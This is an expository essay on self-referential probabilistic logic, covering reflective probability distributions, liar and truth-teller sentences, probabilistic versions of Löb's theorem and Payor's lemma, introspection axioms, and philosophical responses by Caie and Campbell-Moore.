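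If P('the agent takes A') is exactly 0, there is no ratio to compute. Designers of such agents often exclude this case with a rule called playing chicken, which makes the agent take any option to which it assigns probability 0. Under this rule, there is a consistent world in which the agent takes A because P('the agent takes A') = 0. But that world has probability 0 according to its own P, so it is a poor guide to how good option A is.

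Fallenstein suggested experimenting with an agent that doesn't condition on its choice. It writes each option's payoff as a formula, computes the formula's expected value from P, and picks the option with the highest value. In the problem above, option A is worth 10 × (1 − P('G')), which is infinitesimally close to 9, and the agent chooses A.

If several such agents play a game, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein also believed that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective distribution under which the agents play it, but had not checked the proof carefully.

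The infinitesimals are useful in games such as matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If ℙ gave the second player's heads a probability above 1/2, the first player would certainly show heads, so the second would certainly show tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 fails in the same way, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The first player's heads must also have probability 1/2, because otherwise the second player's choice would be certain. In each model, a player's choice can then depend on whether the value of P for the opponent's heads is infinitesimally above or below 1/2, much as the truth of a liar sentence depends on the remainder.

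But an agent of this kind ignores any connection between its own choice and the choices of others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Fallenstein's agents would always betray each other in a single game, even if they ran the same program and were bound to choose alike. Updateless decision theory was meant to avoid that result, and Fallenstein offered the construction only as something to play with while looking for a better one.

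## Can a different self-referential sentence bring the contradiction back?

The existence theorem implies that no sentence can bring the contradiction back. A reflective distribution gives every sentence of L' a probability, including any sentence devised later. But the theorem doesn't show which probabilities self-referential sentences can have, and some of these sentences look so likely to produce a contradiction that they seem to cast doubt on its proof.

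### A rule for interval sentences

Let S be a finite union of intervals with rational endpoints. The intervals may be open, closed or half-open, may extend to infinity, and may consist of a single number. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves

G if and only if P('G') lies in S.

For the liar with threshold p, S consists of all numbers below p. In general, let x = ℙ(G). There are three places where x can be:

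- **Inside S, away from its edges.** Some open interval around x, with rational endpoints, contains only numbers in S. ℙ is certain that P('G') lies in that interval, and hence in S. That claim is equivalent to G, so x must be 1.
- **Outside S, away from its edges.** By the same argument, ℙ is certain that P('G') is not in S, so x must be 0.
- **On an edge of S.** Every open interval around x contains numbers in S and numbers outside it. Reflection therefore doesn't settle whether P('G') lies in S, and ℙ can give that claim probability x.

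The permitted values for G are therefore every edge of S between 0 and 1 inclusive, plus 1 if it lies inside S and 0 if it lies outside S. At least one value is always permitted, because if S has no edge in that range, it contains either every number from 0 to 1, so 1 is permitted, or none of them, so 0 is permitted.

The table gives some examples, in which p, a and b are strictly between 0 and 1 and a is less than b.

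| Claim equivalent to G | Permitted values of ℙ(G) |
|---|---|
| P('G') is below p | p |
| P('G') is above a | 0, a and 1 |
| P('G') lies in (a, b) | 0, a and b |
| P('G') lies outside (a, b) | a, b and 1 |
| P('G') is p | 0 and p |
| P('G') is not p | p and 1 |

Let G be the sentence "P('G') is outside (0.2, 0.6)". ℙ(G) can't be 0, because 0 is well outside the interval, so ℙ would give G probability 1. ℙ(G) can be 1, which is also well outside the interval. If ℙ(G) is 0.2, ℙ gives probability 0.2 to P('G') being at or infinitesimally below 0.2, and 0.8 to its being infinitesimally above. If ℙ(G) is 0.6, ℙ gives probability 0.6 to P('G') being at or infinitesimally above 0.6, and 0.4 to its being infinitesimally below.

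The sentence G, "P('G') is not p", directly denies an exact value, and ℙ(G) can be either p or 1. If p and ℙ(G) are both 0.3, the exact claim P('G') = 0.3 is true, and ℙ gives it probability 0.7 because it is the negation of G. If p is 0.3 and ℙ(G) is 1, the exact claim is false, and ℙ gives it probability 0. If p is 1, the two permitted values are the same, so ℙ(G) must be 1, and ℙ is wrongly certain that P('G') is not 1, as with the liar with threshold 1.

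(The rule assumes that T has no axioms about P. An axiom that keeps P between 0 and 1 can remove a permitted value at either end. For example, it would let T prove the sentence equivalent to "P('G') is 0 or more", which could otherwise have probability 0.)

### Truth-tellers

The sentence G, equivalent to "P('G') is above a", is a truth-teller, the opposite of a liar. If ℙ assigns G probability 1, it also assigns probability 1 to "P('G') is above a", so G must have probability 1. If ℙ assigns G probability 0, it assigns probability 1 to "P('G') is below a", so G must have probability 0. Both assignments are self-fulfilling, like the agent's two beliefs about which option it would take.

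*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* reaches the same three values, 0, a and 1, and finds no obvious way to narrow them down. Maurmann was dissatisfied because the corresponding question about provability has a definite answer. If T proves that a sentence is equivalent to its own provability in T, then by Löb's theorem T proves the sentence. A probabilistic version of the theorem might have shown that truth-tellers must have probability 1.

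No such theorem is possible, because each of the three values occurs in some reflective distribution. Every permitted value of every interval sentence also occurs in some reflective distribution, which we can prove by repeating the fixed-point argument while holding the value of G fixed.

Let v be a permitted value for G, and let A_v be the set of distributions in A with ℙ(G) = v. For each ℙ in A_v, let f_v(ℙ) contain the members of f(ℙ) that also lie in A_v. We need to check the conditions of Kakutani's theorem again:

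1. A_v is compact and convex, because limits and weighted averages preserve the equation ℙ(G) = v. Each f_v(ℙ) is convex for the same reason.
2. The graph of f_v is closed, because it is the part of the graph of f in which both distributions belong to A_v.
3. Each f_v(ℙ) is non-empty. The open-interval facts of ℙ require P('G') to be near v. If v is an edge of S, there are rational numbers as near to v as we like both in S and outside it. T and the facts are therefore consistent with G and also with "not G". We put weight v on a complete theory of the first kind and 1 − v on one of the second. If v is 1 and lies inside S, T and the facts are consistent with G, and we put all the weight there. If v is 0 and lies outside S, we put it all on a theory that contains "not G".
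4. A_v is non-empty, by the same choice of weights without the facts.

Only the third step assumes that v is permitted. For the liar with threshold 0.3, fixing ℙ(G) at 0.5 would make every f_v(ℙ) empty, because the facts would imply that G is false and no distribution could then give G probability 0.5.

So any truth-teller has at least three reflective distributions. The one with ℙ(G) = a is not a mixture of the other two, because such a mixture would not be reflective.

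Reflective distributions could already assign different probabilities to sentences that T leaves open, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic. With truth-tellers, they can differ even if T contains every truth of ordinary arithmetic. L' has a truth-teller for each rational threshold between 0 and 1, and the argument still works if we fix all their probabilities at once, choosing 0 or 1 for each separately. So there are uncountably many reflective distributions over the same T.

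### The Löb sentence

Curry's paradox uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The same reasoning would prove any other claim.

Replacing "true" with "provable in T" gives a proof of Löb's theorem. Maurmann explains that this version would prove every sentence θ if T could trust its own proofs. A reflective distribution can trust its own judgements about closed conditions such as P('θ') = 1, so either the existence proof contained a mistake or Löb's argument had to fail at some other step. Maurmann had checked the existence proof, so looked for the failure in Löb's argument.

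Let θ be any sentence, and let L be a sentence for which T proves

L if and only if (if P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1).

The attempted proof runs as follows.

1. ℙ is certain that if L holds and P('L') > 0, then P('θ') = 1. This follows from the definition of L and coherence.
2. If ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ is certain that P('L') > 0. This is open-interval reflection, which applies because "above 0" is an open condition.
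3. If ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ gives positive probability to P('θ') = 1. The theories that contain L have positive weight, and by the first two steps almost all of them contain P('θ') = 1.
4. If ℙ(L) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1. This is the closed-interval principle.

Step 4 is the right-hand side of L, with the function ℙ in place of the symbol P, so we seem to have proved L. If we could conclude that ℙ(L) = 1, then ℙ(L) would be above 0, and step 4 would give ℙ(θ) = 1 for every θ, including the sentence 0 = 1.

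That conclusion requires ℙ to assign probability 1 to step 4, but so far we have only shown that step 4 is true of ℙ. Step 4 is equivalent to "ℙ(L) = 0 or ℙ(θ) = 1". Both alternatives are closed conditions, and open-interval reflection doesn't guarantee that ℙ assigns probability 1 to closed conditions that are true of it. The argument therefore stops at step 4, without even showing that ℙ(L) is positive.

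If ℙ(θ) is below 1, step 4 implies that ℙ(L) = 0. ℙ then assigns probability 1 to P('θ') < 1, so L is in effect a liar sentence and behaves like the earlier sentence H, which is equivalent to "P('H') is 0 or less". The conditional inside L is true of ℙ, even though ℙ(L) = 0. Maurmann accepts this as an unwelcome consequence of the reflection principle.

If ℙ(θ) is 1, the probability of L depends on how well ℙ knows that value. For any θ,

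ℙ(L) = ℙ(P('θ') = 1).

If ℙ(L) is positive, ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('L') > 0, and L then holds exactly when P('θ') = 1. If ℙ(L) is 0, then P('θ') = 1 also has probability 0, because it implies L. In both cases, L has the same probability as P('θ') = 1. If θ is 0 = 0 and we have added the axiom P('0 = 0') = 1 to T, that probability is 1. If θ is the liar with threshold 1, it is 0, even though ℙ(θ) = 1.

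L can be adjusted, for instance to "if P('L') > ε, then P('θ') ≥ 1 − δ" for small positive ε and δ, but Maurmann tried different combinations of strict and non-strict inequalities and found that none could rescue the argument. Step 2 works only if the condition on L is open. Continuing after step 4 requires the whole conditional to be open. A conditional holds whenever its condition fails, so "P('L') fails the condition" must also be open, which makes the condition closed. No condition on L can meet both requirements here. If ℙ(θ) is below 1 − δ, the adjusted L is again a liar sentence, and its probability is exactly ε, the only value at which "above ε" and "at least ε" differ.

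### Löb's theorem with thresholds

Another approach is to ask whether Löb's theorem has a true counterpart for probabilities. A natural candidate is that, for any r > 0, ℙ is certain of θ whenever it is certain of the sentence "if P('θ') ≥ r, then θ".

This is false for every reflective distribution. Let θ be the sentence "0 = 1". Since ℙ(θ) = 0, ℙ is certain that P('θ') < r. It is therefore also certain of "if P('θ') ≥ r, then θ", because the condition fails, even though ℙ(θ) = 0.

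The counterexample works for any consistent system that, for every positive margin, is certain of what it proves to within that margin and certain that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to within that margin of 1. Open-interval reflection guarantees the second condition for each sentence φ, because ℙ(φ) and ℙ(not φ) sum to 1 and ℙ is certain of both values to within any positive margin.

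The usual proof of Löb's theorem, translated into thresholds, relies on three rules about what ℙ is certain of:

| Rule | Does open-interval reflection provide it? |
|---|---|
| If ℙ is certain of φ, it is certain that P('φ') ≥ 1 − c | Yes, for every c > 0 |
| If P('φ') ≥ r, then the sentence "P('φ') ≥ r − s" has probability at least 1 − c | Yes, for every s > 0 and c > 0, but not for s = 0 |
| If P('if φ then ψ') ≥ 1 − a and P('φ') ≥ 1 − b, then P('ψ') ≥ 1 − a − b | Yes, up to an infinitesimal error that the proof can absorb |

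The second rule holds whether or not ℙ(φ) is below r. If ℙ(φ) is below r, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the rule's condition being false. If ℙ(φ) is at least r, it is strictly above r − s, so ℙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence P('φ') ≥ r − s. By reflection, ℙ then also assigns probability 1 to the claim that this sentence has probability at least 1 − c. With s = 0 there is no gap between r − s and r, and the rule can fail if ℙ(φ) is exactly r.

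The proof needs s to be 0. Suppose that L is equivalent to "if P('L') ≥ 0.9, then θ", where θ is again 0 = 1. The three rules make ℙ certain of "if P('L') ≥ c, then θ" for any number c above 0.9, such as 0.901. If they also made ℙ certain of it for c = 0.9, ℙ would be certain of L and then of θ. Instead, ℙ gives L probability 0.9, because θ is false and L is therefore equivalent to "P('L') < 0.9", the liar with threshold 0.9.

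### Payor's lemma

Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* diagnoses the failure differently. Löb's proof combines beliefs, and beliefs lose strength when combined. If "if φ then ψ" and φ each have probability above 0.9, it follows only that ψ has probability above 0.8. Payor's lemma gives some of the same results with weaker rules. It states that if T proves "if it is provable that (if x is provable, then x), then x", then T proves x. Proofs of this type are partly of practical interest because they can lead programs that read each other's source code to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

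In Demski's version, "has probability above p" replaces "provable", for a fixed p between 0 and 1. The proof needs only two rules. If the system proves x, it must also prove P('x') > p, and if it proves "if x then y", it must prove that P('y') > p whenever P('x') > p. The second rule can keep the same threshold p because the implication is proved, not just probable. Demski had not checked whether the axioms he had in mind were consistent with a sensible P. *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki entry last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version only as a possibility.

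*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) argues that the 2013 framework satisfies both rules. It treats "T proves x" and "ℙ(x) = 1" as interchangeable, but Demski objected in the comments that they are not. The liar with threshold 1 has probability 1, but it is neither true nor provable.

The objection matters because the second rule can fail when "proves" means "gives probability 1 to". ℙ may give probability 1 to "if x then y" and probability exactly p to both x and y, and then P('x') can be infinitesimally above p while P('y') is not. The lemma then fails too. Let x be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "P('y') > p", where y is the sentence "if P('x') > p, then x". The premise of the lemma reduces to "if x, then x", so the lemma would require ℙ(x) = 1.

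But we can fix both ℙ(x) and ℙ(y) at p and repeat the fixed-point argument. We can choose values of P('x') and P('y') near p so that either P('y') > p, which makes x and y both true, or P('y') ≤ p and P('x') > p, which makes both false. Putting weight p on a theory of the first kind and 1 − p on one of the second satisfies all the conditions, so some reflective distribution has ℙ(x) = p.

We can repair the lemma by adding axioms to T. Whenever T proves a sentence φ, we add P('φ') = 1, and whenever it proves "if φ then ψ", we add P('φ') ≤ P('ψ'). We repeat this for whatever the enlarged theory proves, and so on. The final theory is consistent because all the added axioms are true if P always returns 1. The existence proof still works, because every coherent distribution that is certain of the final theory satisfies the same inequalities. For any finite set of sentences, we can therefore choose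 rational values near their probabilities, in the same order, and keep the value 1 where the axioms require it. The final theory satisfies both of Demski's rules when "proves" has its ordinary meaning, so it proves x, and every reflective distribution over it gives x probability 1.

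## Can the distribution know that it is reflective?

The attempted proof of Löb's theorem stopped at a statement that was true of ℙ but of which ℙ was not certain. The reflection principle is also true of every reflective ℙ, so we can ask whether ℙ is certain of it. The answer depends on which version of the principle we mean:

1. The single facts are the open-interval facts of ℙ, such as "0.69 < P('φ') < 0.71" for a φ with probability 0.7. ℙ is certain of every one of them.
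2. The outer principle is open-interval reflection itself. It is not a sentence of L', so it has no probability.
3. The inner principle is the nearest thing to it that L' can express, with the symbol P in both places.

To write the inner principle, let int(x, a, b) be the code of the sentence "a < P(x) < b", with the names of the numbers x, a and b filled in. The inner principle is then a single sentence R:

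for every code x of a sentence and all rational a and b, if a < P(x) < b, then P(int(x, a, b)) = 1.

If we read P as ℙ, R is true. Yet every reflective ℙ gives R probability 0.

The general statement matters for self-trust. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one participant imagined a machine that always acts on the judgements of a certain box. If the box outputs the judgement that its own judgements are unreliable, the machine still acts on them, but it will then see replacing itself with something more reliable as a good action. A machine can therefore have sound beliefs about each particular matter and still lack a reason to keep itself as it is.

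### The inner principle and the liar with threshold 1

Let G be the liar with threshold 1, and let ψ be the sentence "−1 < P('G') < 1". Since ℙ(G) = 1, ℙ assigns probability 1 to ψ. Suppose ℙ also assigned probability 1 to R.

1. Applied to G with the endpoints −1 and 1, R yields "if ψ, then P('ψ') = 1".
2. ℙ is certain of ψ, so it would be certain that P('ψ') = 1.
3. T proves that ψ implies G, so P('G') should be at least as high as P('ψ'), which makes it at least 1.
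4. But ψ puts P('G') below 1, so ℙ would be certain of a contradiction.

The third step needs an extra assumption. Because ℙ is coherent, it never gives G a lower probability than ψ, but T has no axioms that make the symbol P behave the same way. We can supply this assumption in either of two ways.

One option is to add the axiom P('ψ') ≤ P('G') to T. This axiom belongs to the family that repaired Payor's lemma, and the existence proof still works with it.

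The other is to choose a coding in which the liar is itself the claim about its own code. No sentence has the code 0 under the prime-number scheme, so we can assign 0 to the sentence "−1 < P(0) < 1". Then int(0, −1, 1) is 0, and R yields "if −1 < P(0) < 1, then P(0) = 1". That can hold only if P(0) lies outside (−1, 1).

With either addition, R implies the negation of a sentence that has probability 1, so ℙ(R) = 0.

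### Liars with lower thresholds

We can drop the extra assumption by using liar sentences with thresholds below 1. Let G now have threshold p, where 0 < p < 1, and let ψ be "−1 < P('G') < p". Since ℙ(G) = p and ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P('G') > −1", ℙ(ψ) is also p.

ψ is itself a sentence of L', so open-interval reflection applies to it. Its probability is below 1, so ℙ is certain that P('ψ') is below some rational number less than 1. The claim P('ψ') = 1 therefore has probability 0.

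The instance of R for this liar is "if ψ, then P('ψ') = 1". The second half of this conditional has probability 0, so the instance is as probable as the negation of ψ, which has probability 1 − p. This is 0.7 when the threshold p is 0.3, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. R implies all these instances, so its probability is at most 1 − p for every p below 1, and is therefore 0.

With threshold 0.3, the theories that contain G have total weight 0.3, and in their models P('G') is below 0.3 by an infinitesimal δ. ψ is true in these models, so R would require P('ψ') to be 1. R fails in almost all of them because P('ψ') is infinitesimally close to 0.3. An error of only δ about the probability of G comes with an error of about 0.7 about how certain ℙ is of ψ, because an infinitesimal shift moves P('G') across the edge of the interval, and R requires full certainty that P('G') is inside the interval whenever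 it is.

Asking for slightly less than full certainty doesn't help much. Suppose we replace "= 1" in R with "> 1 − ε", for a small positive rational ε. For every threshold p below 1 − ε, ℙ is certain that P('ψ') is below 1 − ε, so the corresponding instance still has probability 1 − p. The weakened principle therefore has probability at most ε.

### Armstrong's question

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong came upon this problem in the 2013 discussion. He was the reader who feared that the system would have theorems with probability 0, and his sentence G was equivalent to "−1 < P('G') < 1". After Christiano's answer that we can prove ℙ(G) = 1 but the system can't, Armstrong asked whether the system was then unable to prove

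if −1 < P('G') < 1, then P('−1 < P('G') < 1') = 1,

which is the instance of R for his sentence.

Another participant replied that the draft describes a function, not a proof system, so one must first define "the system". The natural candidate is T together with all the individual facts about ℙ. That theory cannot prove Armstrong's conditional. If it could, it would also prove P('G') = 1 (by the step that needs the extra assumption) and therefore "not G". But ℙ assigns probability 1 to everything this theory proves, and it assigns probability 0 to "not G".

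Armstrong then wondered whether the single facts might also make the system inconsistent, since such an innocent-looking addition does. They can't, because the existence proof showed that T is consistent with all of them together.

According to Christiano, each instance of the reflection schema is true and has probability 1, and the general statement is also true but has probability 0. This is right if an "instance" is a single fact about ℙ, but not if it is an instance of R, since the instance for the liar with threshold 0.3 has probability 0.7.

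The general statement R can be true and still have probability 0. R is true in the complete theory that describes ℙ exactly, with P standing for ℙ. But if T includes Peano arithmetic, every reflective distribution gives that theory probability 0. The probability goes instead to theories describing functions that differ from ℙ by infinitesimals, and almost none of those functions is reflective.

### Introspection as an axiom

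The same gap between what holds and what one can assert appears in axioms for probability. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024), the journal version of their 2022 paper, uses the name RKf for the theory that turned out earlier to be inconsistent with axioms of self-knowledge. Under the rule it calls Necessitation, whatever RKf proves has probability 1. RKf is a theory about a symbol, which we again write as P, and does not single out a particular distribution.

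The axiom refuted there in full, that any sentence with probability 1 is certain to have probability 1, is one of four related principles. For each, we can ask whether RKf stays consistent with it as an axiom and whether it is true of a reflective ℙ. Cieśliński and colleagues answer the first question, and the answer to the second follows from the earlier sections.

| Principle | As an axiom added to RKf | As a statement about every reflective ℙ |
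|---|---|---|
| If φ has probability 1, it is certain that it does | Inconsistent | False: the liar with threshold 1 is an exception |
| If φ has probability below 1, it is certain that it does | Inconsistent | True, by open-interval reflection |
| If it is certain that φ has probability below 1, then it does | Inconsistent | False: the same liar is an exception |
| If it is certain that φ has probability 1, then it does | Consistent | True, by the closed-interval principle |

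The second row is the closest parallel to R, because the principle is true of ℙ but inconsistent with RKf. To derive the contradiction, let λ be a sentence equivalent to "P('λ') < 1".

1. Suppose that λ has probability below 1. By the new axiom, it is certain that it does, so λ is certain and has probability 1. This contradicts the supposition, so the theory proves P('λ') = 1.
2. By Necessitation, it is certain that P('λ') = 1. So λ is certainly false and has probability 0, which contradicts the first step.

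The first step is also valid for a reflective ℙ, and it is how we know that the liar with threshold 1 has probability 1. The second step is not valid, because we proved ℙ(G) = 1 by reasoning about ℙ from outside, and ℙ need not assign probability 1 to what we prove that way. In RKf we cannot reason from outside, because Necessitation applies to every consequence of an axiom.

The principle in the first row may still be true in some models of RKf. In such a model, λ would be true and have probability below 1. A reflective ℙ avoids the contradiction in the opposite way, by giving the liar probability 1 while also assigning probability 1 to the statement that the liar's probability is below 1. In both cases a principle can hold without being an axiom, but a different principle holds in each.

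Even Necessitation is a rule that the theory follows but cannot state as a theorem. Everything a reasonable theory proves should have probability 1, but Cieśliński and colleagues show that no consistent theory containing RKf can prove this about itself. Their proof uses a self-referential sentence, though 0 = 1 is enough. The theory refutes 0 = 1, so it proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0. If it also proved that all its theorems have probability 1, it could prove that 0 = 1 is not one of its theorems. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent theory.

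The journal version adds an example about time. Van Fraassen's principle requires your present probability for a sentence to be a, conditional on your later probability for it being a. Suppose you follow this principle, and let λ be a sentence equivalent to "my later probability for λ is below 1".

1. Suppose that your probabilities stay the same and your later probability for λ is below 1. Your present probability for "not λ" is then positive. But "not λ" amounts to "my later probability for λ is 1", and van Fraassen's principle requires λ to be certain conditional on that. This is impossible, since λ is false in that case. So if your probabilities stay the same, your later probability for λ is 1.
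2. By Necessitation, you are certain of that conditional. If you were also certain that your probabilities will stay the same, you would be certain that your later probability for λ will be 1. Van Fraassen's principle would again require λ to be certain conditional on "not λ".

So you cannot be certain that your probabilities will stay the same, even if they will. Cieśliński and colleagues take this as evidence against van Fraassen's principle. They also think the failure of the introspection axioms fits the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument, made on other grounds, that we cannot always know our own states of mind.

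### Weaker principles

According to the *Walkthrough*, the 2013 draft already pointed out that a reflective ℙ that was certain it was reflective would lead to a contradiction. The draft discussed weakening the principle further, but left open whether any version could be both true of ℙ and believed by ℙ while keeping the interesting behaviour of reflection.

The liar argument suggests widening the interval as well as lowering the certainty. For a fixed positive rational ε, consider the conditional

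if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

Every reflective ℙ assigns probability 1 to this for every sentence φ and all rational a and b. If ℙ(φ) lies outside [a, b], ℙ assigns the condition probability 0. If ℙ(φ) lies in [a, b], it lies strictly inside the wider interval, so ℙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence inside the outer quotation marks, and therefore also to the claim that this sentence has probability above 1 − ε.

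It doesn't follow that ℙ is certain of the general statement, with "for every code x" in front, because a non-standard model has extra whole numbers, some of which fit the definition of a sentence's code in that model although no actual sentence has them as its code.

Some reflective distributions assign probability 1 to the negation of the general statement. To get one, we add to T the axiom that the conditional fails for some code, and repeat the existence proof. Any finite collection of open-interval facts involves only finitely many sentences, so we can make the conditional fail for a sentence not among them. The fixed-point theorem then yields a reflective ℙ that assigns probability 1 to the conditional for each actual sentence and also to the claim that it fails for some code.

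Logicians call a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves a claim for each whole number separately but also proves that some number is an exception. Cieśliński and colleagues find this defect in a stronger version of RKf that includes an axiom of countable additivity, and consider it almost as bad as inconsistency. The construction does not rule out another reflective distribution that is certain of the general statement, so it leaves the draft's question open for this principle.

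*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* still lists a slightly less demanding version of Christiano's question as an open problem. The problem is to find which weaker notions of reflection would allow a distribution to be coherent and reflective and also assign high probability to its own reflectivity. A commenter there called this the key next step and would have been content with any probability above 0.

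The commenter suggested using expected values instead of intervals. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the complete theories, weighted by μ. The proposed condition requires the expected value of a quantity to equal the expected value of the distribution's own estimate of it. For quantities that depend on the distribution itself, the commenter started with a version restricted to continuous ones, which change only a little when the distribution's values change a little. This excludes the quantity that is 1 when P('G') is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, because it jumps at 0.3, and the liar depends on that jump.

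The condition on expected values also requires less self-knowledge, because ℙ can be very uncertain about its own probabilities as long as its errors cancel out. Take a sentence φ with probability 0.5, and let the quantity be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The condition allows ℙ to assign probability 1/2 to P('φ') = 0.2 and 1/2 to P('φ') = 0.8, because these average to 0.5. Open-interval reflection forbids this because it requires certainty that P('φ') is near 0.5.

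The post conjectured that one could define a distribution satisfying a reflection principle for expectations, which it credits to Fallenstein. A follow-up dated 10 December 2015 is titled *Existence of distributions that are expectation-reflective and know it*. If the title is accurate, the answer to the draft's question is yes for expectations, though this kind of self-knowledge is looser.

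## What else could be given up instead of exact self-knowledge?

Open-interval reflection gives up exact self-knowledge and keeps the other premises of the contradiction: the diagonal lemma, coherence, and a single probability for each sentence. Other responses to the liar paradox keep more self-knowledge but drop one of those premises, or change what the liar sentence is about.

### Languages that cannot express the liar

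The most direct response is to use a language that cannot express the liar sentence. Campbell-Moore describes two kinds. In a hierarchy of languages, the lowest has no word for probability, the next can mention only the probabilities of sentences in the lowest, and so on, so no sentence can mention its own probability. The other kind is a single language in which "the probability is at least 1/2 that" works like the word "not". It attaches to a sentence rather than to a code for one, so the diagonal lemma, which relies on codes, does not apply.

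Exact self-knowledge is then easy. Campbell-Moore gives an example in which an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball at random and tells an agent only whether it is yellow. Suppose the ball is blue. The agent learns that it is not yellow, so she gives blue and red probability 1/2 each. She would do the same if the ball were red. Since her probability for blue is 1/2 in both of the cases she considers possible, she is certain that this probability is exactly 1/2.

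Treating probability as an operator like "not", or using a hierarchy of languages, limits what can be said about sentences in general. For example, "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extreme degrees of belief" means Annie is certain that there is some sentence to which Billy gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The operator language cannot express "there is some sentence". A hierarchy can, but only for sentences on lower levels, and it splits one notion of probability into infinitely many. If probability instead applies to codes of sentences and the language contains arithmetic, the diagonal lemma holds and the liar sentence can be constructed again.

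### Incoherent degrees of belief

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) takes the conflict as a reason to doubt coherence. The philosopher Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, sets out the assumption about self-knowledge on which Caie's paradox relies. It must be possible for a rational thinker to satisfy two conditions for every sentence φ:

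- If her credence (degree of belief) in φ is at least 1/2, she has credence above 1/2 that it is.
- If her credence in φ is not at least 1/2, she has credence above 1/2 that it is not.

This requires much less than certainty, but the liar sentence G with threshold 1/2 still refutes it for coherent thinkers. G is equivalent to the claim that the thinker's credence in G is below 1/2. If her credence in G is at least 1/2, then she has credence above 1/2 that it is at least 1/2. That is equivalent to credence above 1/2 in "not G", so coherence puts her credence in G below 1/2, which is a contradiction. If her credence in G is below 1/2, then she has credence above 1/2 that it is below 1/2. That is equivalent to credence above 1/2 in G, which is also a contradiction.

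Only the first half of this argument requires her credences in G and "not G" to sum to 1. If she drops that rule but still gives equivalent sentences equal credence, she can satisfy both conditions by giving G at least 1/2 and "not G" more than 1/2.

The usual objection to incoherent credences is that, for ordinary sentences, any incoherent set has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth however the facts turn out. But the truth of G depends on the thinker's own credences. Let x be her credence in G and y her credence in "not G", and measure inaccuracy by the sum of the squared distances from the truth values 1 and 0.

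- If x is at least 1/2, G is false, and the inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)². Its smallest value is 0.25, at x = 1/2 and y = 1.
- If x is below 1/2, G is true, and the inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 0.25.

The most accurate credences are therefore 1/2 in G and 1 in "not G", which sum to 1.5. A coherent thinker can do no better than 1/2 in each, with an inaccuracy of 0.5.

The betting argument doesn't favour coherence here either. It assumes that people will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if a sentence is true, at a price equal to their credence in that sentence. Normally, it shows that a bookmaker can then guarantee a profit against anyone with incoherent credences. But a bookmaker who knows a coherent thinker's credence x in G can guarantee a profit against her too. If x is below 1/2, G is true, so the bookmaker buys a ticket on G from her for x and collects 1. If x is at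 least 1/2, G is false, so the bookmaker sells her a worthless ticket on G for x. She loses at least 1/2 either way. Campbell-Moore reports that Caie modifies the arguments from accuracy, betting and calibration to allow for self-reference, and finds that they no longer show that credences must be coherent.

Campbell-Moore disagreed in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie* (2015). According to its abstract on PhilPeople, the reply shows that coherence does not cause the failure of introspection. It also finds that Caie's modified accuracy criterion conflicts with considerations about betting, depends on how one measures inaccuracy, and itself leads to failures of introspection. If so, a thinker who gives up coherence to gain self-knowledge may still not get it. In her dissertation, Campbell-Moore suggests judging the accuracy of possible credences from the standpoint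 of the agent's current ones. She also suggests that an agent in this position should not bet in line with her credences. This fits the calculation above, where the price the agent names decides whether the ticket pays.

### Ranges in place of single values

Campbell-Moore's own theory lets some sentences have a range of probabilities. It adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, in which a step-by-step procedure labels sentences true or false but leaves the liar sentence without a label.

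The theory starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure over the worlds that represents what the agent believes there. The urn example needs three worlds, one for each colour. The procedure first settles sentences that mention neither truth nor probability, so "the ball is blue" is true at the blue world and false at the others. Next it settles "the probability of blue is 1/2" as true at the blue and red worlds, then "it is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2", and so on. Later steps never reverse earlier ones, so the procedure eventually reaches a fixed point, where another step would change nothing.

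Some sentences may remain unsettled at a fixed point. Suppose three worlds have weight 1/3 each, and φ is true at one, false at another and unsettled at the third. The probability of φ is then the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

The liar G with threshold 1/2 is equivalent to "the probability of G is not at least 1/2". The procedure can settle G as true at a world only after settling it as false at worlds with total weight above 1/2, and as false only after settling it as true at worlds with total weight at least 1/2. Since each requires the other first, the procedure never settles G at any world, and G's range is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

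The final theory uses classical logic, in which every sentence is true or false in a given model. It does this by counting as false any claim of the form "φ is true" or "the probability of φ is at least α" that the procedure has not settled as true. So "the probability of G is at least 1/2" is false in the final model, and G itself holds. But the claim "G is true" is false, because the procedure never settled G.

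Campbell-Moore uses this gap between G and "G is true" to restate introspection. The usual negative principle is that if the probability of φ is not at least α, the agent is certain that it is not. G violates this principle because its probability is not at least 1/2, but the agent is not certain of G, which has no definite probability. Campbell-Moore's version applies only if it is *true*, in the sense of the theory's own truth predicate, that the probability of φ is not at least α. G does not meet this condition, so it no longer violates the principle. She changes the positive principle in the same way. Both principles then hold at every fixed point, provided that the agent has the same probabilities in all the worlds it considers possible. For sentences that the procedure settles everywhere, this is exact self-knowledge.

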